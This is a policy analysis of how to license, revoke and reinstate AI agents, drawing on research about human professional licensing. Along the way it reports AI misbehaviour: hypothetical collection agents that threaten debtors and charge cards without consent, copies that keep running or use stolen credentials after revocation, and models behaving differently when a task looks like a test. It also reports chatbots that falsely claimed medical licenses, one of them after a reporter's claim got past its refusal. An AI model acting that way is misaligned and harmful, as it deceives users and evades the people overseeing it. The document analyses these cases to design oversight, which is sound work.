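Sharif's draft would require anyone who checks an agent to reject it if its credential has been revoked, but a technical draft cannot oblige a business to check. The draft also puts the details about the agent, including the limits on what it may do, in an optional part of the certificate. Older software that does not recognize this part will still accept the certificate but miss those limits.

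The law therefore has to specify who must check an agent's license. A collection agency's card processor is a better choice than its phone company. The processor handles the money and knows that its customer is a collection agency, while the phone company might not know that a machine was speaking, because the agency could send AI calls over an ordinary line. The hospital that owns the debts could refuse to send account files to an unlicensed agent. The developer could stop answering requests from the agency's account, which would stop every copy of the agent that relied on the rented model.

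These companies also need a reason to comply. The Cicero bill would prohibit anyone from "knowingly" aiding unlicensed AI care. A pharmacy that never checked might not know that a license had been revoked, so the bill could give pharmacies a reason not to check. Under a better rule, a business that skipped a required check would share liability for the harm, while one that checked and relied on an error in the authority's list would be protected.

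An operator can also be bound by promises its agent makes after revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a principal who has presented an agent as authorized can remain bound to someone who deals with it in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If the agent offers a payment plan an hour after the revocation order to a debtor who doesn't know about it, the collection agency may have to honor the plan. This protects the debtor and gives the agency a reason to stop the agent quickly.

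### Reaching every copy

An agent may start helpers that act on its behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes making each helper's credential depend on the credential of the agent that created it, so that revoking the first credential would invalidate all the others. Helpers created without permission would have no credential to revoke, but a business that checked for one would turn them away. A copy that stole a working credential and its key could use them only until the business learned of the revocation or the credential expired.

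These measures limit a copy's dealings with others, but the copy may keep running. Sharif's draft adds a "kill switch," a secure web address where an authorized person can order the operator's platform to halt the agent. If the address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. The switch depends on a platform that the operator may own or pay for. A halted agent also needs a new certificate before it can resume, which makes sense after a revocation but is cumbersome when the agent is suspended for only a few hours.

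The authority should confirm that the copies have stopped. It could require the agency to record when it received the order and when each copy's last call ended. It could then compare those times with the phone company's bills and the developer's record of requests. If the order arrived at 2:00 and the last call ended at 3:10, the agency would have to explain the 70-minute delay.

### Customers in the middle of a service

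Up to 500 debtors could be on the phone with the agent when the order arrives. If the fault concerns card payments, the agent can safely finish its sentence and transfer the call. If the agent has been threatening people, the agency should cut in immediately with a recorded message that gives an employee's phone number. An agency with 20 employees cannot take 500 calls at once, so it needs to record the message in advance.

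Payment plans that debtors have already accepted should stay in force, and the agency should send each debtor a written copy. Stopping the calls does little harm to most debtors.

Stopping an agent that renews prescriptions can be dangerous, because a patient with two days of blood thinner left may have nobody else to ask. The licensing authority could instead limit the agent to collecting information for a few weeks while doctors approve each renewal. *Law at the Speed of AI* also recommends reducing an agent's scope when a complete stop would cause significant losses.

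The Cicero bill would require companies to plan for a shutdown before they get a license. Each applicant would file a "Wind-Down and Continuity Plan" for bankruptcy, revocation or leaving the market, and the director would have to approve it. The main requirements are:

- The company names another organization, such as a health information exchange, to take over its patient records.
- It transfers all the records within 72 hours, in a format that other providers can use.
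- It sets aside money or posts a bond for the cost of the transfer.
- It keeps malpractice insurance until one year after the legal deadline for patients to sue.

If the company failed to start the plan, the director could carry it out and use the company's bond to pay for it.

This is the most complete shutdown rule in any of the proposals, and licenses for agents in other trades should include it. The insurance requirement is especially useful because patients may discover an injury long after a company has closed. But the plan mainly protects records. The bill does not expressly require the company to find anyone a new clinician, and 72 hours is too long for a patient who needs a prescription tomorrow. The bill also does not list suspension among the events the plan must cover, although a suspension leaves patients in the same position while it lasts. The director could ask for more before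 approving a plan, but a legislature should not rely on that.

### How revoking software differs from revoking a person

Revoking the agent's license stops all 500 copies at once, whereas barring one human collector leaves the agency's other collectors working. This is an advantage when all the copies share a fault, but officials may hesitate to stop an agent that handles half of a state's pharmacy renewals. The authority could reduce this problem by requiring large operators to keep enough staff, or a second licensed agent, to continue essential work.

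The effects can also extend beyond the authority's jurisdiction. The DMV's order against Waymo covers only California, but the company stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cars that run similar software are likely to have similar faults, so the company had good reason to do so. An operator with agents in several states would face the same choice if one state suspended a license.

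Suspending or revoking an agent's license penalizes the operator, and the size of the penalty depends on how easily the operator can replace the agent. An agency that can switch to a competitor's licensed agent the same day loses little. If one vendor supplies the same agent to 200 agencies, a revocation hurts agencies that did nothing wrong, while the vendor may keep the fees it has already collected. The authority therefore needs separate fines for whoever caused the fault.

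The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is a useful example of how to divide responsibility. When the government authorizes a vehicle to drive itself, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties. The government can act against the authorization if the driving software is at fault, or against the operator if it runs the service badly. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which covers the kind of omission California alleged against Cruise.

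An agent license could follow the same pattern. If a developer's model update caused the collection agent to threaten people, the authority would restrict that model version in every licensed collection agent. If the agency caused the threats by adding "do not accept a first refusal" to the prompt, the authority would act against the agency, and others could continue using the model.

#### The near copy under a new name

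After a revocation, the agency's owners could form a new company, give the agent a different voice, change five sentences of its prompt and apply again. The new prompt would have a different fingerprint, and a search for the old name would find nothing. Brokers sometimes find new jobs after misconduct too, but they keep their names and public records.

The Cicero bill would require criminal background checks for a company's responsible official, its medical director and anyone who owns 10% or more of it. Losing a company's AI license is not a crime, so people whose previous company lost its license could still pass. A company licensed in one state can usually get a license in another unless it is in poor standing, which a new company would not be.

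The authority can make this harder by asking every applicant to disclose any revoked agent that shares its owners, managers, instructions or tools. Hadfield and colleagues want identification systems to record an agent's "genealogy," the earlier versions it came from, even after someone has copied, split or merged them. They would also expect an agent's profile to list the models and suppliers behind it. With these records, an authority could search for related agents by their parts as well as by name. It could also compare two prompts directly, since changing five sentences out of 200 leaves most of the wording intact.

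A dishonest applicant could still rewrite everything. The best protection is to test each new agent on the cases that earlier agents failed. A near copy that still threatens debtors will fail those cases under any name, while one in which the fault has been fixed may deserve a license. The authority should reserve a longer ban for the people who hid the fault.

### How an agent can return

California suspended Cruise's permits without setting an end date. It gave the company a list of steps for reinstatement and refused to restore the permits until it was satisfied that Cruise had completed them. This is better than suspending a license for a fixed period, such as 90 days, because waiting does not improve software. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

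Waymo's repairs after May did not prevent the November incidents, which shows why the authority should test a repair itself. The DMV now wants evidence that Waymo's vehicles can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision.

The evidence has to come mostly from the situation that went wrong. Thousands of miles on open freeway would not show how Waymo's cars handle construction zones. If the cars passed through 300 construction zones without an incursion, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%. At 1,000 such zones a month, there could still be ten incursions a month. A state that wanted a rate below 0.1% would need about 3,000 clean passes, many of them on test tracks or in simulation.

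The collection agent could return in stages. It would first have to pass a retest on the calls it had failed, and then the original licensing test, in case the repair had broken something else. For the next few weeks, employees would approve each card charge. The agent could then take 1% of calls, as a new version would, and gradually take more if a week of grading every call found no serious errors.

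Revocation should follow when suspension has little chance of working, for instance because the operator lied about the fault, ran an unlicensed copy during the suspension or repeatedly failed the same test.

### What an order should name

An order that names only "the agency's collection agent" invites arguments about which software it covers. Suppose the authority finds that the agent has been charging cards without clear consent since the agency changed its prompt in October. A useful order would contain:

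| Part of the order | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | License 412 and the current manifest: the rented model's version, prompt 38 and payment tool 2.0 |
| Related versions | Any agent with the same payment tool, or with instructions adapted from prompt 38, until it passes the consent test |
| Operator | The agency, its affiliates and any company that takes over the agent |
| Responsible people | The official who certified the manifest and the manager who approved prompt 38 |
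| What must stop | Card charges immediately; all other calls by 6 p.m. |
| Who must refuse the agent | The card processor, the phone company, the hospital and the model's developer |
| Customers | Employees take over open cases; existing payment plans continue; the agency refunds disputed charges within ten days |
| Hearing | Within ten days of a request; the suspension continues until then |
| Return | 3,000 simulated card payments without a charge that the debtor had not agreed to, then a supervised period |

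The table's entry for related versions needs the most care. It covers versions that share the parts that probably caused the fault, and an operator can get an exemption by passing one test. A rule covering every agent on the same model would stop hundreds of operators whose agents take no payments, and one covering only prompt 38 would let the agency save the file as prompt 39 and resume.

The authority should not automatically punish the people it names in the order. The manager who approved prompt 38 may have relied on test results that somebody else falsified, and should have a separate hearing before losing the right to run another agent. But the authority should record the names from the start, so that it can recognize them on the next application.

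## What research says about whether professional licenses work

Research suggests that much of the benefit of professional licenses comes from something other than fear of losing a career. The clearest success is in midwifery, where simple entry requirements were followed by fewer deaths in childbirth. Among financial advisers, the content of an exam affects later conduct, but most advisers who commit misconduct keep working in the industry. In home repairs, stricter licensing goes with higher prices but not with happier customers. Screening could work better for AI agents than it does for people. Personal fear would mostly disappear, however, because revoking an agent's license costs its operator money without ending anyone's career.

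### Why a license might help or hurt

The usual economic argument for licensing starts with customers who can't judge quality. Suppose policyholders hire public adjusters but can't tell careful ones from careless ones:

| Adjuster | Cost of handling a claim | Value to the policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Careless | $400 | $500 |

If half of the adjusters are careful, a policyholder who can't tell which ones are will pay at most the average value of the service, $850. That doesn't cover a careful adjuster's costs, so the careful ones leave. The careless adjusters who remain create $100 of net value per claim. A license that kept them out would raise this to $200.

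Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to fall in markets like this, and that minimum standards can make people better off in some cases but not all. If careless service in the example were worth $700, careful adjusters would still leave, because the average value would be only $950. But each claim would then create $300 of value, and the license would reduce that to $200. Leland also concluded that a profession that sets its own standards will probably set them too high.

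In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger tested Leland's conclusions under other assumptions. The decline in quality still appeared to be a general problem, but some of his other results failed if the best suppliers gave up the least by entering the trade. Customers' ignorance alone therefore does not justify a license. AI agents could fit either set of assumptions, because a careful agent costs more to build and test, but a copy of it may cost no more to run than a copy of a careless one.

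*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a license as a requirement to invest in training. Training makes good work easier and gives professionals less reason to cut corners where customers can't see. In this model, licensing tends to help customers who care a lot about quality, at the expense of those who would rather pay less. A family with a $300,000 fire claim may want a highly trained adjuster, while someone with a claim for a cracked phone may prefer a cheaper one.

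Other economists doubted that licenses exist mainly to benefit customers. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that licensing let doctors limit their own numbers, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If AI agents were licensed, human professionals might push for a test that no agent could pass, while large AI companies might push for one that only they could afford.

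### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that a license can protect customers. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states required midwives to have licenses. At the start of this period, most women gave birth at home with one midwife or doctor responsible. Researchers can therefore link the license to the outcome more directly than in a modern hospital, where many specialists treat each patient.

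The study compares changes in maternal deaths in states that adopted a law with changes in other states over the same years. In simplified form, its equation is

ln(*M*) = *bL* + state effect + year effect + other factors

where *M* is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births and *L* is 1 if the state required a license and 0 if it didn't. The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for changes that affected the whole country. The other factors include the number of doctors and the quality of water and milk. The estimate of *b* was about −0.076, or 7.3% fewer deaths, and it stayed between −0.075 and −0.080 as the researchers added more factors. In absolute terms, licensing went with about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an average of 648.

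Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If the whole effect was among their patients, the death rate for those patients fell by about 18%.

The researchers found no meaningful link between the midwife laws and deaths from tetanus or from infections unrelated to childbirth. Those deaths should have fallen too if the states that licensed midwives had also been improving hygiene in other ways. Maternal deaths had not started to fall before the laws took effect.

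The requirements varied greatly. Eight of the 18 states with records from before and after the law asked only for basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Five required an exam, and five required graduation from a midwifery school. Even the least demanding laws were associated with about 5% fewer deaths. The estimate for the school requirement was larger, but too imprecise to show that requiring school worked better than the other rules. The effect was stronger in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced the laws more strictly.

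Many of the laws limited what midwives could do as well as who could become one. Several states banned midwives from using forceps, and New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor when labor became abnormal. Similar rules for an agent would limit its permissions and require it to transfer difficult cases to a person. The study can't separate the effect of these rules from that of the entry requirements, so a state that adopted only an exam for agents might lose part of the benefit.

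Before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife. Insurance claims and debt collection already have protections such as lawsuits and conduct rules, so a new license would probably add less. Anderson and colleagues also review modern studies with weaker results. In one, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest dentist licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental services cost more in those states. In another, requiring doctors to supervise certified nurse midwives had no detectable effect on babies' birth weight or injuries.

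### Home repairs and the cost of licensing

Customers who hire someone online can read reviews, which might make a license less useful. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a large platform for home improvement services. The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' trade magazine JLC.

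The platform verified professionals' licenses and displayed the result. To separate the license's effect from that of the professional's other qualities, the researchers used differences in when the license was displayed. Customers responded more to reviews than to a verified license, and there was some evidence that they treated the two as substitutes. An independent survey of consumers was consistent with these findings.

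An earlier version of *Consumer Protection in an Online World* also compared states with different rules. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition, higher prices and no improvement in customer satisfaction. But satisfaction is an incomplete measure of quality, because a homeowner can see whether an electrician was polite and punctual but may not discover bad wiring until it starts a fire years later. The study is therefore better evidence about work that customers can easily judge, such as painting, than about work with hidden dangers.

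Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing reduced an occupation's surplus, the total benefit to workers and customers after subtracting costs, by 12% on average. In an occupation that created $1 million of surplus, workers would lose $84,000 and customers $36,000, for a total loss of $120,000.

Customers valued the licensed service more, but only enough to offset 80% of the higher price, or $8 of a $10 increase. Workers recovered 60% of the cost of the required training through higher wages, and total employment fell.

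Every state licenses doctors, so the study had no unlicensed state to compare, and its figures don't show that licensing doctors is wasteful. Licensing also looked better in the study for occupations that more states license. That is a reason to start with agents in widely licensed trades and to be cautious about Bovell's proposal to license any autonomous agent that spends money.

### Financial advisers after misconduct

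*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) examined the records of about 1.2 million US financial advisers, all registered with FINRA, from 2005 to 2015. About one in 13 had a record of misconduct, defined narrowly as regulatory offenses, criminal offenses and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favor. The median settlement was $40,000.

Employers often punish misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who commit it in a given year have lost or left their jobs by the next year, compared with the usual turnover of 19%. But 44% of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year, though they tend to earn less. So of every 100 offenders, about 50 keep their jobs and another 22 soon find new ones, which means roughly 72 continue to advise customers.

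Financial advisers with records of misconduct tend to join firms where more of their colleagues have such records, and these firms are less likely to fire people for new offenses. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and between a quarter and a third of all offenders had offended more than once. Customers could have avoided much of the harm by checking BrokerCheck, but evidently many didn't check or didn't understand what they found.

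The study can't show how much misconduct the threat of punishment prevents, because the data don't distinguish advisers who stay honest out of fear from those who would be honest anyway. It does show that the threat is milder than it sounds. Much of the threat also comes from employers, who can fire an adviser but can't bar them from the industry.

#### A change in the exam

Exams appear to have some effect on conduct. In 2010, the share of the investment adviser qualification exam covering rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, and technical material took its place. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared people who had passed different versions of the exam but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had taken the older version, with more ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

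The researchers concluded that the exam changed what people considered acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge of the rules. People who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave employers during scandals. According to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a summary from one researcher's university, the exam affected the least experienced advisers most. It had little or no effect on people who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry, and it mattered less at firms where misconduct was common.

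A quarter is a large effect for a change in the mix of questions. But the study compares two versions of an exam, so it doesn't show how advisers would behave with no exam at all.

#### Moving to a more lenient regulator

Someone whom FINRA bars from brokerage may still be able to sell insurance. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) describes a broker whom FINRA permanently barred in 2017. The broker denied the allegations and appealed. In January 2022, a national database still listed the broker's North Carolina insurance license as active.

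To find out how common this was, the researchers matched FINRA's records from 2010 to 2020 with those of other regulators. About 396,000 people had left FINRA's system, and a third of them were still licensed to work in finance elsewhere, including more than 50,000 with insurance licenses. Nearly 12% of those with insurance licenses had a record of serious misconduct, compared with under 5% of brokers registered with FINRA. Serious misconduct here excludes customer settlements.

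The table shows the share of each group that had new misconduct reported in a year. The second row covers people whose only remaining license was for insurance.

| | No record of serious misconduct | Record of serious misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Current FINRA brokers | 0.36% | 2.00% |
| Former brokers with an insurance license | 0.24% | 2.64% |

Former brokers with clean records did slightly better than those who stayed, so changing regulators is not in itself a warning sign. Former brokers with bad records did worse than similar brokers who stayed, but this may be because the worst offenders are more likely to leave. The real rate in insurance could be higher than 2.64%, because state insurance records are patchy. The researchers found only three states whose standard license search showed misconduct.

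State insurance departments also vary in strictness, acting against anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100 licensed sellers a year. Industry influence may be part of the reason. Of 1,240 state legislators on committees that oversee insurance, 7.5% were licensed to sell it. In Oklahoma, 42% were or had once been licensed.

More than 90% of the brokers who left FINRA's system but stayed in finance already had another registration, so they only had to drop their FINRA one.

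A newer study, *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025), tested what happens when one regulator becomes stricter. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to push high-risk brokers out. The study found that thousands of them left FINRA's system as a result, but 98% of those who left now hold state insurance licenses. Among all brokers who moved from FINRA to insurance, over 90% are allowed to sell not just simple policies but also annuities, which are complex retirement products. Those with earlier misconduct continued to have more misconduct than others.

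FINRA's rules did remove risky people from brokerage. For customers as a whole, the benefit was much smaller than the number of departures suggests.

### Mortgage brokers and their bonds

State licensing of mortgage brokers gives some evidence on whether to license a firm, its employees or both. Backley, Niblack and colleagues (2006), in *License to deal*, counted 28 states that licensed only the firm and 18 that also licensed individual employees. A firm is easier to sue than an employee and can't easily move away, so it has reason to watch its staff. But an employee dismissed by one firm can join another, and individual licenses are meant to prevent that.

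Wisconsin began licensing both firms and individuals in 1988, and Minnesota began licensing firms in 1999. Foreclosures fell in each state when its law took effect. Wisconsin usually had more foreclosures than Minnesota, but the gap was smaller when both laws were in force than before 1988. Researchers took this as a tentative sign that licensing individuals has some benefit beyond licensing firms.

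Wisconsin also had fewer brokers, with 0.32 per 1,000 owner-occupied homes compared with 0.52 in Minnesota. It had only slightly fewer mortgage applications, but people of color seeking subprime loans (expensive loans for borrowers with weak credit) faced significantly higher refusal rates there. The researchers, who were graduate students, called their results more suggestive than conclusive. Two states are too few to rule out other causes, such as a local recession.

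Kleiner and Todd (2007), in *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, found that states with stricter bond or net worth requirements for mortgage brokers had fewer brokers, slightly higher broker earnings and fewer subprime loans, but also more foreclosures and a larger share of high-interest loans. Strict requirements might have driven out good small brokers and left borrowers with worse choices, or states with more bad loans might have adopted stricter rules. Kleiner and Todd didn't claim to have determined which explanation was right. In slides about the study, Kleiner (2008) wrote that licensing "does not look like a silver bullet" and reported finding no consistent effects from other broker rules.

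Bonds for AI agents may still be useful despite this finding, because they can compensate injured customers even if they don't improve quality. But a state shouldn't assume that a larger bond means better service. Basing the bond on the number of decisions an agent makes would be safer than requiring the same large sum from every operator.

Congress later required licenses for individuals. The U.S. Code's *Secure and Fair Enforcement for Mortgage Licensing Act of 2008* (2011), or the SAFE Act, defines a loan originator as an individual who takes applications for home loans and offers or negotiates their terms. National Mortgage News' *High failure rate on mortgage licensing exams* reported that three in ten originators who had taken the national test had failed it, although it was meant to be entry-level.

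The test therefore stopped some people, at least until they retook it. The failure rate doesn't show whether those people would have made worse loans than the ones who passed. Comparing loans from before and after the Act wouldn't settle this either, because the housing market collapsed at about the same time and lenders tightened their own standards.

None of these studies covers insurance adjusters or debt collectors, so they can't show whether licenses in those trades protect anyone. Honigsberg and colleagues studied people who sell insurance, not those who settle claims. States that exempt insurers' own employees from licensing, as Washington does, could compare how often licensed adjusters and exempt employees draw complaints or have payments corrected on similar claims. They should do this before designing an adjuster's license for software.

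### What would carry over to AI agents

A license can work in at least five ways: it can screen out bad providers, encourage skill, make people afraid of losing their livelihoods, inform buyers, and exclude repeat offenders. Some of these would carry over to software better than others.

| Effect of the license | For an AI agent, compared with a person | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Potentially stronger | Realistic tests and a gradual launch |
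| Skill | Different, and potentially cheaper | A test that rewards the right conduct |
| Fear of losing a livelihood | Much weaker | Penalties for the operator and its managers |
| Information for buyers | Weak for the public, stronger for businesses that check automatically | Current records for each version |
| Excluding repeat offenders | Stronger for exact copies, weaker for altered ones | Records shared across trades and states |

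#### Screening

An authority can test an agent on 3,000 difficult debt collection calls before granting it a license, which it can't do with a human applicant, and it can retest the agent at any time. Some midwife laws exempted midwives who had already practiced for a certain number of years, a common compromise because it is hard to take away someone's existing job. A state has no similar reason to let an old agent keep its license after failing a new test.

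One limit of the tests is that some models tend to behave differently when a task looks like a test. A mistake in screening an agent would also apply to every copy of it. Suppose 10% of applicants are unfit and a test catches half of them while passing everyone who is fit. An agency that hires 500 human collectors who passed will have about 26 unfit ones. If it instead runs 500 copies of one agent that passed, there is about a 5% chance that all 500 are unfit and a 95% chance that none are.

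An agency that uses copies of one licensed AI agent has the same average number of unfit collectors as an agency that uses licensed people, but it faces a small risk that every copy is unfit. Human licensing can tolerate an imperfect exam because its errors are spread over many people. An agent license needs a second safeguard after the test, such as limiting the agent to 1% of calls at first.

#### Skill

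Shapiro assumes that a professional who has paid for training keeps the skill and benefits from using it. An agent doesn't pay for its training, and switching it to a new model can suddenly remove a skill. So the license would have to influence the people who build and set up the agent.

A test can do that through its content, much as the adviser exam did. It would work differently, because an agent has no early career in which an exam could shape its sense of right and wrong, but an operator that wants to pass will adjust its agent to whatever the test rewards. The operator will focus on the agent's answers about debt law or on how it treats confused or frightened debtors, depending on which makes up most of the score.

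Requiring skill could cost far less for AI agents than for people. In Wisconsin in 2005, a mortgage originator paid $400 in license and exam fees, and a review course with its textbook could cost another $430. At those prices, preparing and licensing 500 originators would cost $415,000. Grading 3,000 test calls for an AI agent costs about $20,000, and the result applies to every identical copy.

The 12% loss that Kleiner and Soltas estimated can't simply be applied to agents. Workers bore most of that loss, largely because they had to pay for training, and with software there is no worker to bear it. The operator would pay instead and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. For a small operator that makes few calls, the cost per customer could still be higher than for a human.

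#### Fear of losing a livelihood

A person considering misconduct has to weigh the gain, *G*, against the chance of being caught, *p*, and the loss that would follow, *L*. Punishment deters someone who cares only about money if

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a human debt collector could earn an extra $3,000 a year by threatening debtors, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A loss of more than $30,000 would make the threats unprofitable on average, and losing a job might cost the collector that much. Now suppose an agency could collect an extra $300,000 by having its AI agent press debtors harder, with a 50% chance of being caught by the state. The loss would then have to exceed $600,000. Losing the agent's license might cost the agency far less if it could quickly switch to another agent, and Minnesota's bond for collection agencies is at most $100,000.

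If the state checked random calls well enough to raise the chance of catching the agency to 95%, a loss of about $316,000 would be enough to deter it. Checking calls is easier with software, because the operator can record every call and the authority can choose which ones to review. The manager who approved the instructions also still has a career to lose, so naming that person in the license would preserve some of the deterrent effect of licensing people.

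For human professionals, the threat of losing a license is also weaker in practice than on paper. About 72% of advisers who commit misconduct stay in the industry, and Nebraska revoked only about one insurance license for every 1,800 it issued. According to an older Econlib encyclopedia entry, licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed competitors more eagerly than they discipline licensees, partly because professionals dislike reporting colleagues. Officials may find it easier to suspend an AI agent than a colleague, but they could still hesitate to upset a large operator.

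#### Information for buyers

The home repair study suggests that most customers would pay little attention to an agent's license. In some trades, the people dealing with the agent couldn't act on that information because they don't choose the agent. A debtor, for example, doesn't choose the debt collector. If the debt is a hospital bill, the hospital chooses the collection agency, and it may care more about how much money comes in than about how the agent treats people.

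Reviews are also a poorer guide to agents than to plumbers. A plumber with 200 good reviews is probably still good this year, but an agent's reviews may describe a model that its operator replaced last month. If licenses and reviews are substitutes, as some evidence suggests, a license is more useful when reviews go out of date this quickly.

The public record would be even more useful if it showed, for each licensed version, how many decisions the authority had checked, how many serious errors it had found and when the version went into use. Few debtors or patients would read this, but a hospital could refuse to hire an agency whose agent had a bad record. A card processor's software could also check the license before every payment, which homeowners don't do with electricians.

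#### Excluding repeat offenders

A record of past errors should predict future errors better for an unchanged agent than for a person, who might reform. If the agent mishandles bankruptcy calls today, it will probably mishandle them tomorrow. Once the operator changes the agent, the old record is much less reliable.

The research on brokers also suggests a risk that a bad agent will move to a more lenient regulator. A company whose agent lost its license to give investment advice could instruct the same agent to sell annuities instead. The company might not even need to apply for a new license, because the agent could already be licensed for both jobs, like most of the brokers who left FINRA but stayed in finance. The Cicero Institute's model bill would also make it easier to move between states.

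States could prevent much of this with a shared database that covers every trade and lists each agent's model, operator and revocations. When one regulator revoked a license, the others would receive a notice and decide whether the same fault mattered for the jobs they oversee. An agent that had invented facts about investments should have to pass a new test before it continued to sell insurance, but one that had only miscalculated a brokerage fee might not need to.

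A database would be less effective against operators that want a badly behaved agent. Some brokerage firms hire advisers with bad records and tolerate new offenses, and a collection agency might likewise choose an agent because it pressures debtors. If a vendor sold such an agent to 50 agencies, revoking one agency's license would leave 49 still using it, so the authority would need to check those too.

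## Choosing between an agent license and the alternatives

A state can hold someone responsible for AI agents without licensing the agents. It can enforce existing licenses, require a person to approve each decision, ban AI from the work, keep a register, or rely on private certificates and insurance. An agent license suits work in which customers can't easily see errors, the errors are hard to undo, and the agent changes slowly enough for a test to stay valid. For other work, an alternative usually costs less or protects people better.

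| Option | Who usually pays for harm | Cost to a small operator | After the agent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent license | The operator, backed by a bond or insurance if the law requires one | High, unless small operators share tests | Notice and a new test for material changes |
| Existing licenses | The company, if someone sues and wins | Low, until a lawsuit | The same rules apply, but nobody checks the new version |
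| Human approval | The professional, the employer and their insurers | Wages for every decision | A person still reviews each decision |
| Ban | Anyone who breaks it; people who go without help bear the rest | The whole business | No version is lawful |
| Registration | The registered party, if the law makes it liable | A form and a small fee | A new entry, with no test |
| Private certification | The operator, then its insurer up to the policy limit | Audit fees and premiums | Regular outside tests, but usually no outside approval of each change |

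### Enforcing the licenses that already exist

In August 2026, California's Business and Consumer Services Agency announced that it would look for companies using new technology to provide medical or other professional services without a license. In November, Rohit Chopra, who heads the agency, said of licensing rules, "There is no AI exception." The agency was then considering court action against companies that break state rules, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

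Supporters of this approach argue that a company's duties don't change when it replaces a person with software. *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, calls AI "at its core, a tool" that doesn't relieve companies of existing obligations. An article in Lawfare adds that state attorneys general have broad mandates to protect consumers and can act before new AI laws take effect. Texas did so in late 2024, when it settled with the health care company Pieces Technology. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) calls this the first settlement over generative AI under a state consumer protection act.

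Whether an AI agent can work under existing licenses depends on the trade. Minnesota licenses collection agencies as companies, so an agency that uses AI callers can comply. Only a person can hold a doctor's license, so enforcing that requirement effectively bans AI doctors unless a human doctor takes responsibility.

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and medical board asked a judge to stop Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot site Character.AI, from practicing medicine unlawfully. According to the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry." When the investigator mentioned feeling sad, empty and tired, Emilie brought up depression, offered an assessment, and said that judging whether medication could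 help was "within my remit as a Doctor." It then claimed to have a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid number. Users had already had about 45,500 interactions with the character.

The company has pointed to disclaimers that its characters are fictional and no substitute for professional advice, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). The state's case depends heavily on Emilie's claim to be a licensed doctor. The state would find it harder to win against a chatbot that diagnosed depression but said it was an AI.

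Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that Emilie injured anyone, so it could act early. But the law it is using provides for an order to stop, not compensation, so an injured user would have to sue separately. One lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). In another, described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that bad advice delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism.

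Lawsuits also deal with one company at a time. A month after Pennsylvania sued, a reporter tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and those on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). Replika, one of the five, first declined to give medical advice, but gave a license number after the reporter told the chatbot that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

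Companies can also respond by rewriting their advertisements for an agent without changing what the agent does. Lawyers now advise them to avoid suggesting that AI can perform licensed services, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

### A licensed person who approves each decision

Under this approach, an AI agent may prepare a decision, but a licensed person has to approve it. That person has passed the exams, usually has insurance and could lose their career, so the existing accountability system stays in place. Texas already expects this for consequential insurance decisions.

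Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests a stricter version, with a special credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they signed. The holder would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. Lovén also suggests narrower credentials for particular AI-assisted tasks, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain aircraft. An adjuster could then qualify to approve claims prepared by one kind of agent. The narrower credential seems more useful, because an adjuster wouldn't learn which mistakes the agent tends to make just by being strictly liable.

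Having a person approve each decision is more affordable for small operators than for large ones. At ten minutes a decision and $40 an hour, each review costs $6.67. An operator with 50 decisions a day would need about one full-time reviewer, at $333 a day, and would avoid an expensive test beforehand. An operator with 40,000 decisions a day would need more than 800 reviewers.

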